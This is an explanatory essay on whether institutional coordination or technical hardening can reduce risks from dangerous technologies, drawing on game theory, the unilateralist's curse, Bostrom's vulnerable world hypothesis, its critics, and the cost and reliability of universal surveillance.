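# Can Institutional Coordination Make a World of Dangerous Technologies Safer?

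## What coordination and technical hardening can each do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make civilization's devastation extremely likely unless governance and policing change a great deal. People who have this worry, or milder versions of it, have proposed two broad kinds of remedy. In institutional remedies, states, firms or scientists agree to hold back from something dangerous and set up rules to keep the agreement. Technical remedies change the systems themselves so that misuse does less damage. Most actual policies mix the two, but they work differently and tend to fail for different reasons.

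Residents of a block of flats can agree not to keep anything explosive at home, or the landlord can make the building strong enough to withstand an explosion. British officials faced this choice after May 1968, when a gas explosion on the 18th floor brought down a corner of Ronan Point, a 22-story tower in east London (Institution of Structural Engineers, *An update about Large Panel System (LPS)*). A minister later told Parliament that tall blocks built from large concrete panels had to resist a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch if they used piped gas, and half that if they did not (Hansard, 1984). Many owners strengthened their buildings to the lower figure and kept piped gas out. Safety then depended partly on the tenants, and by 1984 the government had evidence that more of them were using bottled-gas heaters despite repeated warnings. Hansard (1985) records advice that councils should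 weigh enforcing their tenancy agreements, or replacing the heating, against strengthening the buildings to the full standard.

The no-gas rule is a case of **coordination**, in which several actors jointly choose restraint or shared rules that none would keep to alone. The stronger wall is a case of **hardening**, which means changing a technical system, standard or procedure so that misuse fails or does less harm, whoever attempts it. A strong wall works against a tenant who never read the notice and against one who read it and wants the explosion, while an agreement mostly works on people who are willing to be party to it.

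Those people are **reasonable actors**, meaning they want civilization to survive and would accept restraint if others did too. This is a fairly low bar, since a reasonable actor need not be generous or hold back while everyone else goes ahead.

### When agreement is enough

Whether reasonable actors can reach a safe outcome by agreement depends on their incentives, and game theory has a few models of this. Each cell in the tables below gives the row player's payoff first. Higher numbers are better, and all of them are illustrative.

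The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival states can each build a dangerous weapon or hold back:

| | Other holds back | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that builds gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Each state therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A promise does not change this, because a state that expects the other to keep its word still gains by breaking its own. Taking turns does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) cites David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens later won't help today, because he expects no help tomorrow, and both lose their harvests. Repeated play can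 help, because each side can punish the other's last betrayal, and so can an outside penalty that outweighs the gain from betrayal.

The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, looks similar and behaves very differently. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

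In the stag hunt, nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other hunter will do. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag if the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. An agreement that both believe is therefore enough to make them cooperate. A visible first move is also enough, because if one hunter sets out after the stag, the other does best to follow.

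Reasonable actors, as defined above, are in something like an assurance game with one another. *Earth stewardship*, a 2022 paper on environmental policy, argues that if each nation preferred to do its part on climate change once a majority of others had committed to theirs, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination problem with several stable outcomes, some of them better for everyone. This is a large part of the case for optimism about agreements, but it has two weaknesses. An actor may claim to be reasonable while having the payoffs in the first table, and the chance that everyone cooperates falls as more actors are needed. If a hunt needs ten other people and fails if any one of them is absent, each must be about 97% reliable for there to be a 75% chance that all ten show up.

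The third model concentrates on the least careful member. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described public goods whose total supply equals the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person looks after one link. Suppose two laboratories handle the same pathogen and an escape from either harms both. Care costs each laboratory 2. Safety is worth 10 to laboratory A but only 1 to laboratory B:

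| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 8, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **A careless** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

B is better off careless whatever A does. A knows this and would waste 2 by taking precautions alone, so both are careless, even though together they would gain 7 if both took care. If B also valued safety at 10, this would be an assurance game, and promises to take care would be enough if each believed the other. With the current payoffs, either A must pay B to take care (any amount between 1 and 8 leaves both better off), or someone must penalize B for being careless.

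In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian shows that the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of a weakest-link system. Adding members makes the system less reliable if their costs differ, since each newcomer might have the highest cost, but makes no difference if all members are identical. Varian's remedy is a legal standard of due care, under which a party that falls short pays for the other's losses. The standard gives everyone a reason to meet it if the others do, and lets them know which of the many possible levels of effort to expect.

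One advantage of weakest-link problems is that nobody can rely on someone else's effort to replace their own. As theory predicts, Harrison and Hirshleifer found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, the least free riding under weakest-link rules and the most where a single best effort supplies everybody. But this advantage seems to depend on people knowing how much effort is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, a laboratory study, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) found that uncertainty about the required level did the most damage under weakest-link rules, because other players could not make up for one low contribution. With a new technology, often nobody knows the required level.

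Agreement alone can solve the assurance game. It can solve a weakest-link problem only if even the least concerned member values safety above the cost of care, and it cannot solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma. *A taxonomy of coordination problems*, an online essay, concludes that a prisoner's dilemma calls for punishing defection, whereas a stag hunt needs only enough initial buy-in, for instance through a contract that binds nobody until enough people have signed. Writing about environmental treaties in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016), the economist Scott Barrett similarly concluded that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but coordinate relatively easily.

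*Learning from regulatory failure* (2024) gives a rough idea of how often people make agreements without penalties for breaking them. In its experiment, groups managed a shared pool of resources and could talk to each other. Nearly all of them (96%) agreed to conserve the resources, but only about a third set up penalties. The groups with penalties cooperated better, with a median score of about 398 tokens against 358 for those without. Because the groups chose whether to have penalties, some of the gap may reflect existing differences between them. The groups without penalties still did fairly well, which is a reason not to dismiss such agreements entirely.

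### Fewer attempts, or less successful ones

The games concern actors who respond to incentives and to each other. For some technologies the worry is more that a great many people could try something terrible and that one success would be enough. If there are *n* independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance *P* of at least one success is

**P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − s, so all of them fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, and *P* is whatever is left over. As an illustration, with made-up inputs:

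| | Attempts (*n*) | Success rate (*s*) | Chance of at least one success (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 0.01 | about 55% |
| Half as many attempts | 40 | 0.01 | about 33% |
| Each attempt ten times less likely to work | 80 | 0.001 | about 8% |
| Both changes | 40 | 0.001 | about 4% |

Coordination mostly lowers *n* and hardening lowers *s*. Hardening looks better in the table only because the table compares a tenfold cut in *s* with a halving of *n*. When *s* is small, *P* depends almost entirely on the product of the two numbers, so cutting the attempts from 80 to 8 would also bring *P* down to about 8%. The comparison therefore depends on which number people can cut tenfold in practice.

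This depends on who is making the attempts. Suppose 40 of the 80 come from reasonable actors, such as governments racing each other into risky programs, and the other 40 from people who want the catastrophe. A perfect agreement among the reasonable actors removes the first 40 and leaves a 33% chance of disaster. To reduce that further, the parties would have to restrict what everybody else can do, for instance by jointly controlling a key material, or lower *s*. If nearly all the attempts come from a few governments, an agreement among them could prevent almost all of them.

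The formula treats attempts as independent, but they often aren't, because attackers copy methods that work and defenders learn from failures. It also doesn't measure how bad a successful attack is, so it misses the benefit of hardening that limits the damage. And *n* can grow. If a technology becomes cheap enough that 80 attempts become 800, a tenfold cut in *s* only brings *P* back to 55%.

### The unilateralist's curse

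Dangerous research can be published even if nobody is malicious. Suppose 100 laboratories can each publish a dangerous result, all but a few of their staff think publication would be a mistake, and each laboratory has an independent 1% chance of going ahead anyway. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, even a very unwise step is likely to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

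In their model, every actor wants only the common good. Each estimates an initiative's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are unbiased, so the average estimate is about right. But it takes only one actor to go ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further from the truth in larger groups. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor wrongly approves about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. They give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected little harm when he brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, something many others could have done but hadn't.

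Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce the problem. Actors can pool their information, though that fails if the information itself is hazardous. They can also set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, an actor should require an estimated value above 0.54 if two actors could take the step, and above 1 if four could. Finally, they can defer to a group decision, which in the formula replaces 100 chances to go wrong with one. American microbiologists did roughly this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together.

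The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an initiative, because the member with the most pessimistic estimate then determines whether it goes ahead. This applies to treaties that every signatory must ratify and to vetoes in the UN Security Council. Requiring unanimity therefore replaces a bias toward action with a bias toward inaction.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that mavericks such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman have done a lot of good, and that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal deference might not have improved history, though they suspect that people remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. Armstrong (2016) probably gives the more useful answer in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, arguing that institutions usually contain the problem.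 A chemist who finds a promising but possibly toxic drug molecule should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter where no such stages exist, namely for rare extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. The technologies at issue here tend to meet all three conditions, so the general record of mavericks is weak evidence about them.

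### Two complications

The division between agreement, which lowers *n*, and engineering, which lowers *s*, breaks down in two places. First, hardening does nothing until people adopt it, and adoption can take coordination. *The Unreasonable Sufficiency of Protocols* (Rao, Beiko and colleagues, 2023) describes protocols such as hand-washing and internet encryption as codified behavior that works once enough participants take it up. One engineer may invent a safeguard for everybody, but installing it everywhere looks much more like a weakest-link problem.

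A hardening standard can fail because nobody checks that particular buildings meet it, as happened with four London towers by the builder of Ronan Point. Arup's *Structural Robustness Assessment for Large Panel System Tower Blocks with Piped Gas* (2017) reports that the towers still had piped gas, almost fifty years after the standard was introduced in 1968. A 1985 government study had judged the design of this type of tower likely to be adequate, and the council had lost the records. When engineers opened up two flats in 2017, they found load-bearing walls with no steel reinforcement, too weak even for the lower standard. Strengthening the towers enough for piped gas was impractical, so the gas was shut off for good, and safety came from the no-gas rule rather than from hardening.

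The second complication is that actors can coordinate against everyone else. In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, grants that everyone coordinating with everyone would be better than every man for himself, but argues that each step in that direction may not be an improvement. For example, sellers cooperate to fix prices at their customers' expense, and citizens who made sacrifices for Germany and Japan in the Second World War cooperated in ways that harmed people elsewhere.

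Buterin supports this with a simple model in which any majority of a group can seize a fixed prize and share it out. Three players start with a third each. A and B can shut out C and take half each. C can then offer A two-thirds and keep one-third, so both gain at B's expense. B can respond by offering C two-thirds, and the cycle can continue forever because some majority can always gain by overturning the current division. This is a concern for dangerous technologies because a body strong enough to stop everyone else from building something is also a prize worth capturing.

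The essay's safeguards against collusion include secret ballots, rewards for whistleblowers, and spreading control among groups that find it hard to conspire. Some of these fit well with agreements on restraint, since a whistleblower can expose a hidden weapons program as well as a price-fixing ring. Others conflict with them. A secret ballot protects voters because they cannot prove to a briber how they voted, but parties to an agreement on dangerous technology must be able to prove to each other what they have done.

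## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Whether the world needs an institution strong enough to stop everyone else from building a technology depends on how dangerous that technology could be. The worry that science might end in self-destruction is at least as old as the atomic bomb. The EA Forum's reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version to 1945, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or was bound to destroy itself.

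In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A **black ball** is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy.

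### Easy nukes

On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

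In this alternative history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the idea secret, but other physicists are bound to think of it too. He can ask the most likely ones not to publish, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the idea. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student could work it out.

Szilard then recruits Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secret government laboratories. The government cannot tell the public or the courts what the ban is for. It closes university physics departments, which gives many physicists spare time and a strong reason to suspect that there is something to discover. Some of them discover it and tell their friends to show off. Somebody who thinks the ban is a mistake may publish the secret on principle, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Government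 staff accidentally reveal information, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign physicists discover it independently.

A ban on materials would work no better. Civilization can hardly do without metal. The government could outlaw glass and seize batteries, probably only after a few cities had been destroyed, but broken glass would remain for years and people would hide their batteries. In the optimistic version of the story, nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what happens destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing either. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. The danger returns as soon as the survivors' descendants relearn how to make sheet glass and electricity.

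Physics rules out this particular recipe. The main obstacle to building a real bomb is the fissile material, which is hard to make and which governments control. The energy in a bomb is not what makes it expensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale prices. An American B83 bomb, at up to 1.2 megatons, costs only about $8,000 per kiloton.

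### What the hypothesis claims

In the formal version, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point gain capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the **semi-anarchic default condition**. The world is in this condition now, and Bostrom gives it three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
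- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the **apocalyptic residual**, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Today 15% of the population would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by 15% at most and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough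 to justify drastic remedies. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, since the world might leave the default condition in time. Vulnerability could also be temporary. With easy nukes, it would begin when someone discovered the method and end if an affordable defense appeared or if civilization regressed so far that nobody could make the bombs.

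### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Where the danger comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Type-1** | Mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups bring it about | Easy nukes |
| **Type-2a** | A few powerful actors face incentives to do something devastating | Safe first strike |
| **Type-2b** | Very many actors face incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Worse global warming |
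| **Type-0** | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated users would run by mistake | Surprising strangelets |

A technology that is harder to use than Szilard's imaginary battery can still create a Type-1 vulnerability if it is destructive enough. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. If each bomb destroys one city, devastation takes hundreds of attackers, but they don't need to cooperate or even know of each other.

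Reasonable actors cannot solve a Type-1 problem just by promising restraint, because no agreement binds the people who would cause the disaster. They can still cooperate to restrict everyone else. How well this works depends mostly on whether the weapon requires something scarce, as real nuclear weapons do. Prevention is also a weakest-link problem, since a single state that fails to police its own territory may be enough for disaster.

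In a Type-2a case, only a few actors still have the weapon, but their reasons to use it get stronger. Nuclear strategists widely credit missile submarines with stabilizing the Cold War, because neither superpower could expect to avoid retaliation by destroying the other's submarines in a first strike. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion can destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. A country could then survive more or less intact by striking first, but would lose everything if it waited.

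If fear is the only reason to strike, this is an assurance game that requires a lot of trust. Suppose, for example, that a state suffers 10 units of harm if it strikes first (from fallout and a wrecked world economy), 100 if it is struck, and none if there is peace. Each state does best to strike once it thinks the other is more than 10% likely to do so, and each knows that the other is making the same calculation. An agreement would work only if each side were at least 90% sure that the other would keep it. Bostrom also considers a version in which nuclear aggression brings large economic gains, perhaps because new technology has made land or raw materials more valuable. If the gains exceed the harm from striking, a state does better by striking even when it fully trusts the other side, so an agreement would not work without enforcement.

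Coordination can help more here than against Type-1, because the actors are few and most of them want to survive. Bostrom notes that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Engineering can also help. A submarine that nobody can find removes much of the reason to strike first, whatever the two governments think of each other.

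To illustrate Type-2b, Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, where emissions that would cause about 3°C of warming in our world would cause 15 or 20°C. Nobody could devastate civilization alone and almost nobody would want to, but billions of drivers, farmers and firms would each gain by adding a little to the damage. Agreement is harder to reach than in the two-state case, because states have to negotiate on behalf of all these people and each state would like to leave the costly cuts to others. But the agreement can be less strict, because dangerous concentrations take years to build up, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment.

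In the Type-0 example, a high-energy physics experiment destroys the planet by creating strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Analysis suggests that the chance of this is negligible, but an analysis can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute nothing. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the chance of catastrophe in those cases is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the official figure.

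Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have proceeded because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. Suppose they had instead found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten years to settle the matter. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and Bostrom would count a resulting disaster as a coordination failure of Type-2a rather than Type-0.

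Coordination therefore cannot prevent a Type-0 disaster, but this is partly a matter of definition. Shared rules can change what people believe when they make decisions, for instance by requiring an outside team to look for mistakes in the safety analysis. Standards may already have risen since scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued that an experiment was safe enough if its risk was provably small, or at worst comparable to natural extinction risks. According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), this argument would meet much stronger resistance today, though that is no reason to let every new risk hypothesis paralyze research.

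### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, make people's motives less varied, or establish either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He focuses mainly on policing and governance because he thinks the other two can help only a little.

Giving up technology in general would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. This is unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular technologies makes more sense. Enriching uranium with lasers, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would remove one of the main barriers to making bombs.

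The general principle is **differential technological development**, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a defense is much more useful if it arrives before the weapon it protects against than if it arrives ten years after. Bostrom would speed up the monitoring of disease outbreaks and the detection of secret weapons programs, but would be more cautious about speeding up machines that synthesize DNA. When researchers argue, as they sometimes do, that somebody else will develop a technology if they don't, he replies that a scientist who cannot affect when a discovery happens is wasting time and money anyway. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology adds to the risk every month until defenses exist.

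If attack keeps its advantage permanently, differential technological development can only delay catastrophe. People also need a reason to follow the principle. Nielsen objects that nobody has worked out how to align it with the market, which undersupplies safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Taxing technology's harmful side effects is one possible fix, but somebody has to agree on the taxes and collect them, so the principle looks more like a task for governance than a replacement for it.

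Changing people's motives looks weakest against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or about 8,000 people worldwide, and that a new technology lets any of them attack. Disaster follows if the number of attackers it requires is 8,000 or fewer. Nobody knows this number in advance, since it depends on whether one attacker can kill a million people or everyone alive. Bostrom therefore spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 1,000 and 10,000. The risk is then proportional to the logarithm of the residual's size. If half its members have a change of heart,

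**risk after ÷ risk before = log 4,000 ÷ log 8,000 ≈ 3.60 ÷ 3.90 ≈ 0.92**

Dissuading 4,000 of the 8,000 would-be destroyers thus cuts the risk by only about 8%. Bostrom's own rough figure for halving the residual is a 5% or 10% cut, which fits a residual of about a thousand to a million people. To halve the risk, the residual would have to shrink from 8,000 people to about 90.

The same arithmetic applies to hardening. A safeguard that makes each attack half as likely to succeed halves the number of successful attacks and cuts the risk by the same 8%. A tenfold improvement cuts the risk by about a quarter, and a thousandfold improvement by about three-quarters. So modest safeguards do little against this kind of threat, but engineers are more likely to achieve a thousandfold improvement than anyone is to change the minds of 99.9% of fanatics.

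All of this depends on the even spread, which is a judgment about uncertainty rather than a measurement. If people knew that disaster required 5,000 attackers, halving the residual would remove the danger. The figure of one in a million is also a guess, but if it is a hundred times too high and only 80 people would attack, the risk is still about half the original estimate.

Motives matter more when few people can use the technology. A dangerous technique in biology might need specialized equipment for its first few years, and laboratories could screen their staff while others worked on defenses. With a Type-2a vulnerability, it might be enough for two or three governments to become more peaceful.

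For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an action open to almost everyone that saves each person a fraction X of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that an X of less than 1%, which is less than $300 a year for someone who earns $30,000, would tempt half the world. If a great moral awakening raised that threshold from 1% to 2%, it would prevent disaster only where the private gain was between the two. His evidence for the 1% figure is how little most people give to global charity. This is fairly weak, and he concedes that people may sacrifice much more to avoid doing harm than to do good. Still, a government that taxed the action at 3% of income would probably deter more people than the awakening would.

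Bostrom finds that more specific countermeasures are also limited. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery, controls on materials fail if the materials are widely available, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind getting caught. One actor's caution does little to stop others from being reckless. He would start with partial measures such as closer oversight of biology laboratories, but concludes that only much stronger policing (at the extreme, cameras worn by everyone) and global governance could protect against black balls in general. He leaves open whether these would be desirable overall.

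### Is the world vulnerable?

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not try to prove it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The obvious evidence against the hypothesis is that civilization has survived all its inventions so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most powerful inventions are recent. A related argument is that if some simple arrangement of matter could destroy the world, it would have come about by chance long ago. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have occurred naturally in billions of years, and that people who understand the underlying science search deliberately.

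Nielsen describes a planet on which such a search would end badly. It has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium under a very thin coat of inert oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to think one possible. Eventually they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium ignites and burns hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across the planet. The example shows that a world can seem perfectly safe to its inhabitants until they understand it better, and that their ignorance may be their main protection. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, and even if it all works, the example doesn't show how likely anything similar is on Earth.

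Nielsen also formulates a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He deliberately did not make this the exact negation of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. Both hypotheses could be true. A technology that reliably killed a fifth of humanity but never threatened the rest would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's threshold but still friendly by Nielsen's.

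In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) judges that under existing institutions people will probably one day find "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple ways to cause catastrophe. He offers this as an opinion, and suspects that such opinions depend heavily on training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce wildly unexpected effects, while economists mostly haven't. This difference may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show which side is right.

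Nielsen also points out, against the pessimists, that violence between people has fallen over the past four centuries even though science has greatly increased what individuals can do. A common explanation is that norms and institutions improved faster than weapons did. This is decent evidence about Type-2 vulnerabilities, which depend on how ordinary people and governments behave. It is much weaker evidence about Type-1 vulnerabilities, because a society can become far more peaceful on average and still contain a few thousand people who would use an easy nuke.

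The urn metaphor probably makes the hypothesis look more plausible than it should. If every ball eventually comes out, a single black one is enough to make the hypothesis true. But Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that people will never invent most possible technologies because there are so many. A black ball might then stay in the urn, and institutions that steer research would affect whether it did. He now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is instead of whether the hypothesis is true.

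The urn also gives each ball a fixed color, but in reality the color can depend on what has already been drawn. In his 2024 essay, Nielsen observes that a pathogen may be deadly to one population and harmless to another that has immunity, and that long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective missile shield came first. Only some recipes would be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against in any environment. Bostrom acknowledges that differential technological development makes no sense if the colors come as a complete surprise. He suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their color, with elastic bands between some of them and a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once.

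### Danger without a black ball

David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that even if the urn contains no black balls, white and gray balls could accumulate until civilization collapses. He replaces the urn with a robot that explores a landscape in search of rewards. The robot might fall into a trap, which corresponds to drawing a black ball, or it might dig so much that the ground gives way. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

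A system that needs every component fails if any one of them does, so the simplest version of the argument applies the formula for repeated attacks to components instead of attempts. Manheim's example is a farm, which once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, to use made-up numbers, the farm has about a 3% chance of stopping. A modern farm relies on satellite positioning, computer chips, internet connections and remote servers, among many other things. With 50 components that each have a 1% chance of failing, the farm's chance of stopping is about 39%. The old farm could also borrow a neighbor's horse, but a server failure would affect the neighbor too.

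The formula exaggerates the danger, because real systems have backups and engineers replace unreliable parts. Manheim accepts that computer networks are robust, but says this is because people designed them to withstand failures, usually the ones they expected. Hidden dependencies are a bigger worry. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Once a newer system takes over, people also scrap the old equipment and forget how to use it, so they may not be able to go back.

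Manheim says the hypothesis would be refuted if new technology started to favor robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or if people got good at spotting weaknesses in advance. A collapse would also require failures to spread from one system to another, or several systems to depend on the same thing. Some evidence supports each of these conditions for collapse, but "almost certain" is a strong conclusion to draw from them together. A shortage of metallic paint is very far from the death of 15% of humanity, and Manheim thinks the risk on farms is probably not critical yet.

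If Manheim is right, the problem resembles Type-2b, with fragility in place of emissions. A firm can lose only what it has, so it ignores the damage its failure would do to everyone else and spends too little on reliability. Reasonable actors could improve on this by agreeing on standards for backups, and Manheim thinks effective global governance would help. Preventive policing would not help, because nobody in this scenario intends harm. He also recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient, but moderate spending on reliability could backfire. It makes failures rarer without ruling them out, which gives people time to build larger and more tightly connected systems before the next failure.

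## Universal surveillance and world government as remedies

Better standards for backups might be enough to guard against a collapse of the kind Manheim describes. But Bostrom argues that protecting civilization against black balls in general would require two things no society has ever had: preventive policing reliable enough to stop almost every attack, and a global authority that can make states cooperate even when doing so goes against their vital interests. Both are **ambitious interventions**, meaning remedies that would remake the world order. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about the danger and still reject them.

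### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what extreme preventive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio all day, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings and vehicles.

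The design has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. Software and human supervisors also watch the officers. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymized clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

Bostrom says that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. That requires a world GDP per head above $14,000. In 2019, when the paper came out, GDP per head was a little over $11,000 at market exchange rates, so the cost would have been about 1.2% of GDP. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP per head was around $18,000, so the cost would have been about 0.8%. Growth and inflation have since raised the market figure to about $14,000,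 so the claim is now roughly true on both measures, if $140 is still the right price.

The tags would also take a larger share of income in poor countries than the world average, reaching 14% of national income in a country with a GDP per head of $1,000. Richer countries would have to pay for the tags there, because a gap in coverage anywhere could make the system ineffective.

The number of officers needed depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags each wearer once every three years, eight billion wearers would generate about 7.3 million false alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, roughly 76,000 officers could clear them in eight-hour shifts. If it wrongly flags each wearer once a week, the job would take about 12 million officers.

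Reliability seems harder to achieve than affordability. Take a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, and suppose that everyone in the apocalyptic residual tries to release it. The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one of them succeeds:

| Share of attempts the police stop | 8,000 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 100% | about 55% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | about 8% |
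| 99.99% | about 55% | about 0.8% |
| 99.999% | about 8% | about 0.08% |

Easy nukes leave more room for policing failures. If police stop 99% of 8,000 bombers, the other 80 each destroy a city, which is horrific but probably kills less than 15% of humanity.

### Which dangers need which remedy

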